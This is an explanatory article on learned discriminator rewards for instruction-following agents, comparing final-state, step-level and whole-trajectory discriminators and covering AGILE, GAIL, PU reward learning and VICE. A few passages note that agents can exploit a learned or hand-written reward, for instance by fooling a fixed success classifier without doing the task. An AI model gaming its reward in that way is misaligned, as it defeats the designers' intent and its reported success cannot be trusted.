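# Final-state versus whole-trajectory discriminators as rewards for instruction following

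## What can a learned reward look at when it judges an instruction?

In reinforcement learning, instruction following is the problem of training an agent (a robot, say, or a character in a simulated world) to carry out spoken or written commands. The agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A programmer can often write the reward by hand for one fixed task, but this becomes impractical for a large and open set of commands, so researchers have turned to learning the reward as well. They train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell examples of the desired behaviour from the agent's own behaviour, and use its output as the agent's reward.

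Discriminators differ in how much of an agent's behaviour they receive as input. Some receive a single state, such as the one in which the agent stops. Others receive each step in turn, or the complete attempt once it ends. A discriminator cannot enforce a requirement if its input doesn't show whether the agent met it, so the choice of input limits which instructions the agent can learn to obey. It also affects how quickly the agent learns and whether the reward still works in a new building.

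### States, trajectories and returns

Suppose a robot works in a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a bedroom, and its owner may give it any of these instructions:

- (a) "put the cup on the kitchen table"
- (b) "put the cup on the kitchen table without entering the bedroom"
- (c) "put the cup on the kitchen table after closing the window"
- (d) "put the cup on the kitchen table slowly"

A *state* s describes the flat at one moment: where the robot stands, what its gripper holds, where the cup is, whether the window is open. An *action* a is what the robot does next, for instance rolling forward or opening the gripper. The *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the part of the agent that training changes. An agent that follows instructions has a policy with one more input, the instruction c. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the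 start of an attempt to its end:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

In the standard formalism, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, the agent receives a reward R(s, a) at each step. A reward of this form is a *Markov reward*: it depends on the current step and ignores the history before it. The agent tries to maximise the expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory with later ones counting for less:

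R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for setting down the cup has a discounted value at the start of about 0.82 if it comes after 20 steps, and about 0.67 if it comes after 40. A single reward on completion therefore already favours finishing quickly, which suits instruction (a) and works against (d).

An *instruction-conditioned reward*, R(c, s, a), also takes the instruction c as input, so one function can serve all four commands and many others.

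### Why hand-written rewards fail for language

Writing a reward function R(c, s, a) by hand requires writing an interpreter for the whole instruction language. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) give the example of "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The program must accept the shape in any position and orientation, even with irrelevant blue blocks present, and reject everything else. Simple spatial words also need precise definitions. When Bahdanau and colleagues programmed a reward for one test task, whose language had 990 possible instructions, they had to decide whether a block in the top right corner of a grid is "above" a block in the bottom left. They chose to count only immediate neighbours, which they acknowledge was arbitrary. They argue that extending this approach to unrestricted natural language would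 first require solving fundamental problems of language understanding.

The flat raises the same difficulty. Instruction (a) needs a detector for cups and one for kitchen tables. Instruction (d) needs a number for "slowly", which is probably different for a full cup. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) point out in *From Language to Goals* that earlier systems that rewarded agents for completing a task depended on a completion detector designed by hand for the training tasks. Even a detector that runs without error can be the wrong one, because an agent that maximises a reward may exploit it in ways its designer never intended. Gammelli and colleagues give this hazard as one reason for learning from demonstrations. If the program checks only that the cup touches the table, a cup lying on its side in a puddle earns the same reward as an upright one.

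### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an expert demonstrates a task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train an agent on that reward.

*Behaviour cloning*, the obvious alternative to learning a reward, trains the policy to copy the expert's action in each state. It is simple, but small errors carry the agent into states that the demonstrations never covered, where it errs more. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) give this compounding of errors as the reason cloning tends to need large amounts of data. A reward can also be a shorter description of the task than a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in 2000 that the reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete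 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For the command "go to the fruit bowl", Fu and colleagues note that a fruit-bowl detector is a valid reward in every house, whereas the right sequence of actions changes with the floor plan.

Inferring a reward is nevertheless an ill-posed problem. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, the expert's included, and many less trivial rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. Demonstrators also make mistakes, so that sometimes no sensible reward makes their behaviour strictly the best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the second trouble, and with part of the first, by treating demonstrations as random draws in which better trajectories are more likely:

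p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. (Where actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula also includes the probabilities of those outcomes.) Two trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and a trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. This distribution has the greatest entropy of all those that match how often the expert encounters each feature in the demonstrations, so it adds no preference that the data do not require. To learn the reward, the algorithm adjusts it until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. Each adjustment raises the reward of whatever the expert visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the reward of whatever it visits less often.

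Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, which covered about 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Given the start and end of a trip outside the training set, the model predicted a most likely route that shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

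The formula assigns a probability to a whole trajectory, but R(τ) is still a sum. In the taxi model each road segment and each turn contributes its own cost, and no term describes the route as a whole.

### Adversarial imitation

Many algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning are slow, because they must solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the reward. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, avoids this by training reward and policy side by side. It borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the family of methods that grew from it as a repeating loop:

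1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy, and the algorithm stores its steps.
2. The discriminator D trains on a mixture of expert steps and agent steps, and learns to output the probability that a given step came from the expert.
3. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on a reward computed from D, commonly r(s, a) = −ln(1 − D(s, a)).

A step that the discriminator rates at 0.1 receives a reward of about 0.11, a step at 0.5 receives 0.69 and a step at 0.9 receives 2.3. The agent therefore gets more reward when the discriminator mistakes its steps for the expert's. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, and the reward changes with it. The original paper uses the opposite labels, with high outputs for the agent and log D as a cost. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that most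 modern implementations have reversed them.

Ho and Ermon also showed that, with the best possible discriminator, the agent in this contest minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between its own *occupancy measure* and the expert's. This result leaves aside an optional term that rewards randomness in the policy. The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, a policy takes each action in each state.

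Ho and Ermon (2016) tested GAIL on nine simulated control problems. On a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every size of demonstration set, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed roughly as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward. Once the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) observe in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so it can't be reused as a reward to train a new agent.

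### Three kinds of discriminator

The original GAIL learns one task and takes no instruction. Adding the instruction c to the discriminator's input makes the discriminator an instruction-conditioned reward, and the designer must then decide what else to include in the input.

| Discriminator | Input | What the output rates |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state | D(c, s) | whether one state fulfils the instruction |
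| State-action | D(c, s, a, s′) | whether one step looks like a step of someone obeying the instruction |
| Whole-trajectory | D(c, τ) | whether the complete attempt obeys the instruction |

In the state-action form, s′ is the next state, which some methods omit. AGILE (Bahdanau et al.) uses a final-state discriminator and learns from examples of completed goals, without demonstrations of how to reach them. GAIL and AIRL use state-action discriminators. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced AIRL to learn rewards that still work when the environment changes.

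GAIL and AIRL use discriminators that score individual steps, though some papers describe them as judging whole trajectories. Ho and Ermon's GAIL algorithm collects trajectories from the expert and the agent, but its discriminator takes one state and one action at a time. Santana first presents the discriminator as deciding whether an observed trajectory comes from the expert, with a drawing in which entire trajectories score 0.9 and 0.3, and then defines it formally over single state-action pairs. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) writes GAIL's discriminator as D(τ). *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) is more careful, explaining that the demonstrations are trajectories but the discriminator takes triplets of state, action and next state, and the agent maximises the sum of the resulting rewards.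 By 2016, Chelsea Finn and colleagues had proposed a discriminator that does judge whole trajectories, using a single learned score f(τ) for the complete sequence. Fu, Luo and Levine built AIRL partly as an alternative to it.

A reward over steps ranks whole trajectories by their returns, but each return is only a sum of separate step scores. Suppose a robot goes from the hall to the kitchen and back, then to the bedroom and back. If it visits the bedroom first instead, it takes exactly the same steps in a different order, so the sum is the same apart from the effect of discounting. A state-action discriminator therefore can't require "kitchen first" unless the state records where the robot has been.

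Instruction (b) separates the final-state discriminator from the other two. Suppose the hall has a door to the kitchen and a door to the bedroom, another door joins those two rooms, and the cup is on a shelf in the hall. In one attempt, the robot picks up the cup, rolls straight into the kitchen and puts the cup on the table. In another, it carries the cup through the bedroom into the kitchen and puts it on the same spot. Both attempts end in the same state: the robot is beside the table with an empty gripper, the cup is on the table, and the window is unchanged. Both attempts obey (a), but only the direct one obeys (b).

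A final-state discriminator receives identical input from the two endings, so it must give them the same score, however many examples it has trained on. Applying it to every state along the way does not by itself help, because it is trained to classify whether a state fulfils the instruction, and a robot still holding the cup has not yet done so, whether it is in the bedroom or the hall. A state-action discriminator receives the step through the bedroom door and can score it low, but the agent will avoid the bedroom only if that loss outweighs any reward the detour gains at other steps. A whole-trajectory discriminator also receives the crossing, but it gives a single score after the attempt is over, so the agent has to discover which of its many steps lowered the score.

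## How does a discriminator that sees only goal states train an agent?

A final-state discriminator cannot distinguish the direct route from the detour through the bedroom, but examples for it are easy to supply. Teaching it instruction (a) requires only pictures of cups on kitchen tables. Bahdanau and colleagues built AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples) around such examples. They limited the method to commands that specify a set of acceptable end states, such as "arrange the red blocks in a circle", and left learning from complete demonstrations to later work.

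### Training the discriminator and the policy together

Like GAIL, AGILE trains two neural networks side by side, the policy and the discriminator D(c, s). The discriminator learns to output the probability that s fulfils c, from two sets of examples:

- The positives are pairs (c, g) of an instruction and a goal state that fulfils it. They come from a fixed dataset G.
- The negatives are pairs (c, s) of an instruction that the agent received and a state that it visited while trying to carry it out. They come from a buffer B, which holds the latest 100,000 such pairs.

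Training adjusts D to minimise the loss

L = E_B[−ln(1 − D(c, s))] + E_G[−ln D(c, g)]

where E_B and E_G are averages over the two sets. A goal state that D rates at 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the second term, while one that it rates at 0.1 adds 2.3. The first term works the other way round and penalises high ratings for the agent's own states.

The agent's reward at step t is a yes-or-no version of the discriminator's output:

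r_t = 1 if D(c, s_t) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The policy maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, plus a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. Since the agent earns 1 at every step in a state that D accepts, it does best to reach the goal early and stay there. In an episode of 30 steps with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal at step 10 and stays earns a discounted total of about 17.4, while one that arrives at step 20 and stays earns about 8.6.

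GAIL's reward, by contrast, rises smoothly with the discriminator's output. Bahdanau and colleagues expected a smooth reward to work for AGILE too, but did not try it.

The policy and the discriminator learn at the same time. In the experiments, fifteen parallel processes trained the policy on rewards from the current discriminator, while a sixteenth trained the discriminator on batches of half positive and half negative examples. Bahdanau and colleagues also capped the size of the discriminator's weights, a step they call crucial.

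### When the agent succeeds, its successes count as failures

Early in training, nearly every state in the buffer fails to satisfy the instruction. As the agent improves, the buffer fills with states that do satisfy it, such as a cup on a kitchen table, but the loss still treats them as negatives.

The loss shows where this leads. Suppose that one particular pair (c, s) makes up a share p of the goal examples and a share q of the buffer. Its contribution to the loss is −p ln D − q ln(1 − D), which is smallest at

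D = p / (p + q)

If a goal state makes up 1% of the examples and 0.2% of the buffer, the discriminator's ideal output is 0.83 and the agent gets its reward. Once the agent has learned to produce that state and its share of the buffer reaches 2%, the ideal output falls to 0.33 and the reward disappears. An agent that always puts the cup on the same corner of the table could therefore lose its reward. A real network can't set its output separately for every state, so the loss of reward is less regular in practice.

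AGILE's remedy is a filter. Before each update, the algorithm ranks a sample of the agent's states by the discriminator's own output, discards the highest-scoring ones as probable successes, and trains on the remaining fraction ρ (rho). Here is how the filter would treat eight invented states from the flat, all paired with instruction (a):

| State | D | Fulfils (a)? | ρ = 75% | ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
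| Cup in the middle of the table | 0.95 | yes | discard | discard |
| Cup on a corner of the table | 0.90 | yes | discard | discard |
| Cup at the table's edge | 0.80 | yes | keep | discard |
| Cup on the kitchen counter | 0.60 | no | keep | discard |
| Cup in the gripper, above the table | 0.55 | no | keep | discard |
| Cup on the kitchen floor | 0.30 | no | keep | discard |
| Cup in the gripper, in the hall | 0.10 | no | keep | keep |
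| Cup on the hall shelf | 0.05 | no | keep | keep |

With ρ at 75%, one correct state remains among the negatives. Lowering ρ to 25% removes it, but also removes the near misses, which would have been the most useful training examples. This batch therefore does nothing to correct the discriminator's current error of accepting the cup on the counter. Because of this tradeoff, Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ for each task.

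### Spatial relations in a grid world

Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE in GridLU, a 5 × 5 grid with blocks of three shapes and three colours. The agent can move, pick up a block and drop it elsewhere, and both networks receive the grid as a small colour image. The first task, GridLU-Relations, has 990 instructions in a simple formal language. For some, the agent must place one block relative to another, such as a red circle above a blue square, and for others it must stand in a given position relative to a block. The researchers had programmed a true reward for this task, so they could compare the learned reward with the true one.

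With ρ at 25%, AGILE's agent ended 99.5% of episodes in a correct state, compared with 99.9% for the best agent trained with the true reward. That true-reward agent was also trained to predict, from stored experience, whether a reward was about to come. Without this extra training, the true-reward agent learned the task less easily than AGILE's agent did.

In these runs, the networks' structure mirrored the grammar of each instruction, an advantage that would not be available with ordinary language. A version that read the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols still reached 97.5%.

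In preliminary experiments without the filter, the discriminator failed to learn a proper reward. With ρ above 25%, agents improved faster at first, but their performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps of a 500-million-step run.

When ρ was too large, the discriminator produced more false positives, rewarding states that did not fulfil the instruction. False negatives, where it refused a reward the agent had earned, stayed below 3% throughout. This pattern differs somewhat from what the formula for D suggests. The false positives plausibly increased because correct states appeared among both the positive and negative training examples, so the discriminator could no longer separate the two groups by whether a state fulfilled the instruction. It then had to rely on other features, which wrong states may share.

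False positives were also common early in every run, at 20–50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these errors helped, and compare their effect to a curriculum. A half-trained discriminator gives some reward for states that are not yet right, so the agent can start learning before it can complete an instruction, and the discriminator becomes stricter as it improves. The filter could produce this progression by itself. While the agent rarely succeeds, near misses rank highest, so the filter keeps them out of the discriminator's training data. Once real successes rank highest, the near misses fall below the cutoff and the discriminator trains on them.

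This remains a hypothesis, since Bahdanau and colleagues did not test it directly, for instance by adding false positives to the true reward. AGILE also lost its speed advantage once the true-reward agent had its prediction exercise, so AGILE may offer one of several ways to cope with a rare reward.

The method needed many examples for such a small world. With 8,000 goal states, about eight per instruction, the agent reached roughly 60%. It needed about 130,000 to reach its best performance.

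The discriminator generalized beyond its training instructions. When Bahdanau and colleagues withheld a tenth of the instructions from training, the agent did as well on those as on the rest. But this test is easier than it looks, because two instructions can describe the same end states, as "put a red circle above a blue square" and "put a blue square below a red circle" do. If the researchers chose the withheld tenth at random, most of those instructions had an equivalent in training.

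### Shapes that nobody programmed

A learned reward is most useful where no programmed one exists. Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no reward function for the second task, GridLU-Arrangements. Its 36 instructions each name an arrangement of four blocks, such as a square, a line or a "snake", and some also specify a colour. About 390 million states count as correct, because each shape can be anywhere on the grid, rotated or reflected, with irrelevant blocks around it. The discriminator trained on 100,000 of these states, about 0.03%.

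The researchers had no true reward to compare policies by, so they trained ten pairs of policy and discriminator and chose the pair whose policy earned the most reward from its own discriminator. They then judged the final states of 200 episodes by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded in 92% of the episodes with four blocks on the grid, but in only 24% of those with four more blocks of another colour. When it failed, it tended to work towards the correct shape until the extra blocks got in its way, and it could not recover.

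That description suggests that the policy is the weak part more than the reward, but the figures aren't enough to confirm this. Choosing a policy by the reward it earns also favours any policy that gets high reward from its discriminator without following the instruction, so the human check matters.

### Reusing the reward after the world changes

AGILE's discriminator, unlike GAIL's, can stay informative after the agent has mastered its task, because the filter keeps most successes out of the negative examples. It also doesn't take actions as input, so it should remain valid when the world changes and the agent has to act differently.

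Bahdanau and colleagues trained the policy and the discriminator as usual, then made every red square immovable. The agent could still complete nearly all instructions, for example by bringing the other block to the red square. But its success rate on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then froze the discriminator and trained the policy further in the altered world, with the discriminator's output as its only reward. The success rate rose to 69.3%.

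The agent regained a little over a third of what it had lost, without any new examples. This partly supports the claim that a reward over goal states carries over to new dynamics. The remaining gap could exist because the policy had not unlearned its old behavior, or because the discriminator misclassified states it had rarely encountered.

### Treating the agent's states as unlabelled

AGILE's filter relies on the discriminator to clean its own training data. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) proposed a more principled correction. They argue that the agent's experience is an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, not only failures. Statisticians already had methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples.

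Let η (eta) be the share of successes in the mixture. Write P for the known successes, N for the true failures and U for the agent's unlabelled states. L₁(X) is the average loss on a set X when every item in it carries the label "success", and L₀(X) is the average loss when every item carries the label "failure". The loss we would like to minimise is

η L₁(P) + (1 − η) L₀(N)

Nobody has the set N. But U is a mixture of successes and failures, so if the agent's successes resemble the known ones,

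L₀(U) = η L₀(P) + (1 − η) L₀(N)

Solving this for the term with N and substituting gives a loss that needs only P and U:

η L₁(P) + L₀(U) − η L₀(P)

Suppose that half the agent's states are successes, and that the discriminator rates every success at 0.9 and every failure at 0.1. Under the label "failure", the loss is 2.30 for a success and 0.11 for a failure, so L₀(U) is about 1.20. Nearly all of that comes from penalising the discriminator for correctly recognising successes. Subtracting η L₀(P), which is 1.15, leaves 0.05, the contribution of the true failures. A large network can overfit until this difference turns negative, which is impossible for a real average loss, so Xu and Denil set a lower bound on it.

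On a walking task, agents trained with the corrected loss and with GAIL both came close to the expert. When a robot arm had to lift an object, the agent trained with the corrected loss learned faster and nearly matched the expert, while the GAIL agent fell short. On the hardest of the three simulated tasks, stacking one cube on another, the agent trained with the corrected loss beat the GAIL agent by a wide margin but didn't match the expert.

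The discriminators' outputs on the lifting task show why. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator continued to accept the expert demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected those it had not seen, because it was memorising its examples. The corrected discriminator continued to accept both.

Each of these agents learned one task without any language, and the positives were all the states of an expert's demonstration, so the experiments support the correction but don't test it on AGILE's problem. The correction also requires guessing η, much as the filter requires guessing ρ. In the lifting task, 0.5 worked best; the discriminator classified everything as a failure at lower values and as a success at higher ones. Xu and Denil point out that η should rise as the agent improves, but they held it constant. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also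 held it constant, again at 0.5. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the approach to agents that receive a target state as their goal.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) tested how much harm mislabelled successes do by using the true reward to remove every successful attempt from the negatives. The agent itself never received that reward. The discriminator judged whole trajectories, but it had the same labelling problem. On instructions such as "go to the yellow key", removing the mislabelled attempts raised the success rate from 52.3% to 99.5% with about 2,000 demonstrations, but only from 98.7% to 99.7% with 125,000. Mislabelling therefore does the most harm when demonstrations are scarce, which is also when a learned reward would be most useful.

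Removing successes in this way requires the true reward, which is missing, so Żołna and colleagues also tried using the instructions instead. They paired each of the agent's attempts with a different instruction, chosen at random. A successful walk to the yellow key then serves as a negative example for "go to the red ball", and the label is almost always right. The discriminator might reject such a pair only because the room contains no red ball, so they added another discriminator, trained to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. With both discriminators, the agent reached 98.9% using the same 2,000 demonstrations and no true reward. This method needs many different instructions, which a system like AGILE has by design.

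### Goal-state classifiers since 2023

Robotics researchers still train rewards on examples of finished tasks, and some have continued to use the agent's states as negative examples. *REBOOT* (2023) did this on a robot hand by adapting VICE, a 2018 method that trains a classifier to distinguish goal images from the agent's own observations. This kind of adversarial training tends to be unstable, and the classifier worked only with strong regularisation.

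*SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, offers both VICE and a simpler classifier trained on successes and failures that a person has labelled. The simpler classifier is fixed, so an agent may find odd states that fool it. VICE keeps retraining its classifier on the states the agent reaches, but this leads to the mislabelling problem.

Several later systems use a fixed classifier trained on more carefully collected negatives. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) spent around five minutes per task steering a robot by hand to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The resulting classifiers were more than 95% accurate, and the researchers could add examples to correct any mistakes. With this reward, some demonstrations, and human corrections during training, their robots learned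 tasks such as fitting memory modules into a motherboard, reaching near-perfect success on almost all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice.

*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) uses the same method with about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. It deliberately includes near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or is touching the wrong slot. AGILE's filter tends to discard such examples. The robot receives a reward only when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85, which makes false positives rarer but risks missing some real successes. *PAKT* freezes the classifier before the robot starts to learn.

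Using labelled failures as negatives solves the mislabelling problem, because a success enters the negatives only if a person makes a mistake. However, these systems lose the advantage of AGILE's single discriminator for many instructions. Johannsmeier and Narang train a separate classifier for each task, because success looks so different from one task to the next. In *WoVR+* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, the instruction only selects which classifier to use. A new instruction therefore requires new examples and a new classifier, whereas AGILE could reward some instructions it had never trained on.

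*WMPO* (2025) gives its reward model short video clips instead of single frames. The last clip of a successful attempt serves as a positive example, and earlier clips serve as negatives. A clip can show whether a cup is resting on the table or still sliding across it, which a single frame cannot.

Large pretrained models could again make it possible to use one reward for many instructions. A general vision-language model can evaluate success without task-specific training, but in a robot experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), it often gave false positives until the researchers tuned its prompt on demonstrations.

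*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) may be the closest successor to AGILE. A language model is given examples of success and failure and writes the reward function as a Python program, then revises the program wherever it scores an example wrongly. In BabyAI, a grid world with English-like instructions, only the last state of each demonstration counted as a success, and the failures came from an untrained agent. With eight demonstrations per task, an agent trained with one program for many tasks reached 92% success, compared with 95% for the true reward. A GAIL baseline with 2,000 demonstrations per task reached 31%. AGILE had to learn the meaning of every word from its examples, whereas the language model had already learned words such as "red" and "ball".

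The program still depends on what its examples rule out. For a task that required opening two doors in a set order, the language model often wrote a reward that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable negative example easily fixes this. But an untrained agent will rarely produce such an example, because it would have to open both doors in the wrong order.

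## Should the goal hold at the end, once, or throughout?

A goal classifier rates single states, but most instructions also specify when the goal must hold. "Touch the wall" requires contact at any one moment, "be at the desk when time runs out" requires the agent to be there at the final moment, and "keep the door shut" requires the door to be shut throughout. Even with a perfect classifier, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour if its training combines the classifier's outputs over time in the wrong way.

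*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) made the timing of the goal an explicit choice. Its method, VICE, splits a task into an *event*, such as "the robot is touching the wall", and an *event query*, which specifies when the event should happen. SERL offers VICE as a reward option.

### Rewards as probabilities

Let p_t be the probability that the event happens at step t, given the state and action at that step. VICE uses its logarithm as the reward:

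r_t = log p_t

A certain event earns 0, an event with probability 0.5 earns −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.6. The logarithm is useful because rewards add up along a trajectory, whereas probabilities multiply. The sum of the log p_t is the logarithm of the probability that the event happens at every step. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward therefore already makes a demand about time, and it is only one of three that Fu and colleagues consider:

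| Query | When the event should happen | Instruction | Probability for one trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | at every step | "keep the door shut" | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T |
| AT | at a given step t* | "be at the desk when time runs out" | p_t* |
| ANY | at least once | "touch the wall" | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T) |

VICE then derives how likely each trajectory would be if the query were true. For ALL, this probability is given by the maximum-entropy formula that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi routes, with log p_t as the reward.

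### Working back from the last step

A *backup equation* gives the value of a step in terms of the value of the step after it. Write Q_t for the logarithm of the probability that the rest of the trajectory, from step t on, satisfies the query. At the last step Q_T = log p_T, and before that

ALL: Q_t = log p_t + Q_{t+1}

ANY: Q_t = log( p_t + (1 − p_t) exp(Q_{t+1}) )

Under ALL, the event has to happen now and at every later step, so a single step where it is improbable lowers the value of the whole trajectory, and no later step can make up for it. Under ANY, the event has to happen now or, failing that, at a later step. Once p_t is close to 1, later steps add little to the value, so the agent has almost nothing more to gain.

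Suppose that trajectory X has event probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and trajectory Y has 0.5 at all three steps. We calculate ANY backwards from the last step. For X, this gives 0.1 at the third step, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 at the second, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.919 at the first.

| Query | X | Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.009 | 0.125 | Y |
| ANY | 0.919 | 0.875 | X |
| AT the last step | 0.1 | 0.5 | Y |

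The event probabilities are the same in every row, and the preference reverses with the query.

These products treat the event at each step as independent of the others, given the states and actions. That's risky when the probability reflects the classifier's uncertainty. If a robot stands still for 30 steps in a wrong state that the classifier rates at 0.1, the ANY formula gives 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96. But classifying the same state 30 times provides no more evidence than classifying it once. The ANY formula therefore requires a classifier that gives wrong states very low probabilities.

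When an action can lead to several next states s′, the equations average over them:

ALL: Q(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

ANY: Q(s, a) = log( p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) E[exp V(s′)] )

Here V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da, a soft version of taking the best action. Fu and colleagues warn that this form is optimistic about chance, because it treats the environment's random outcomes as if they, too, would favor the event. They derive another version that holds the environment's probabilities fixed and suits random environments better. The two forms can rank actions differently. Suppose a safe action leads to success with probability 0.4, and a gamble leads with equal chance to a state where success has probability 0.9 or one where it has probability 0.1. The optimistic form takes the logarithm of the average, log 0.5 = −0.69, and ranks the gamble above the safe action, which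 scores log 0.4 = −0.92. The corrected form averages the logarithms, which gives the gamble −1.20, and ranks the safe action higher even though the gamble succeeds more often.

Conditioning on success is also weaker than maximising it. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) gives the example of two actions that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that starts by choosing evenly between them, then copies only its successful attempts, picks the better action 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Russo proves that this step never makes a policy worse, but it can leave the policy almost unchanged. In their experiments with learned events, Fu and colleagues weighted the bonus for varied actions at only 0.1 or 0.01, which pushes the policy much harder towards the best action.

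### What a discounted sum of goal rewards asks for

AGILE's discounted sum of yes-or-no rewards matches none of the three queries. Take an episode of 30 steps with γ = 0.99:

- An agent that touches the wall at step 5 and walks away earns 0.95. One that reaches the wall only at step 20 and leans on it until the end earns 8.6.
- An agent that sits at the desk from step 5 to step 25 and then leaves earns 18.1. One that arrives at step 28 and is there when time runs out earns 2.2.
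- An agent that opens the door for one step halfway through loses 0.86 out of a possible 25.8. Under ALL, if the event had probability 0.01 at that step, the trajectory's value would fall to about a hundredth.

The discounted sum rewards the agent for reaching the goal state early and staying in it. This does no harm for an instruction such as "put the cup on the kitchen table", since the cup normally stays where the robot leaves it.

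Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, interpret the discounted sum of event probabilities, multiplied by 1 − γ, as the probability that the event holds at one random future moment, where each step is γ times as likely to be drawn as the one before it. Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, begin with an outcome due at a fixed step, as in the AT query, and then let the agent treat the time as unknown and learn a distribution over it. If they fix that distribution to a geometric one, they recover the ordinary constant discount.

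A designer can also get the ANY query by changing the environment. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) gives no reward after the first success, so the undiscounted return is 1 or 0 and its average is the probability of succeeding at least once. The training setup must then detect the success, whereas VICE needs only the probability of success.

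Adding a constant to each step's reward doesn't change which behavior earns the most reward if every attempt lasts equally long. But when attempts can end early, positive rewards give the agent a reason to prolong them. To avoid this, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 1 from the estimated probability of success that it uses as the reward at each step.

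Researchers face the same choice when they count successes, so two success rates can measure different things. Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks, counts an attempt as successful if the object comes close enough to its target at any point. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) notes that this is less strict than requiring success at the end. *SOLE-R1* (2026) also counts momentary successes, such as briefly lifting an object. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) requires success at the end, because a pushed cube often slides through its target by accident.

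### Learning the event probability from examples

A programmer can write the probability of some events by hand, for instance as a function of the distance to a target. This is much harder for "the cloth covers the box", so VICE learns the probability from examples of success. The right examples depend on the query. For ALL, they should represent every stage of a successful attempt, which means full demonstrations; this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. For AT, they are states at the chosen step, and for ANY, they are states when the event first happens. With AT or ANY, the user can supply pictures of the finished task without knowing how to do it.

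VICE trains a discriminator of a fixed form to tell the success examples from the agent's own behaviour:

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / ( p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s) )

Here p_θ is a neural network and π(a | s) is the policy's own probability of the action. The training loop is GAIL's, with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. Substituting the formula for D turns this reward into log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first term is the event reward, and the second rewards the agent for varied actions. This form of D comes from AIRL, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe VICE as the same algorithm applied to examples of success.

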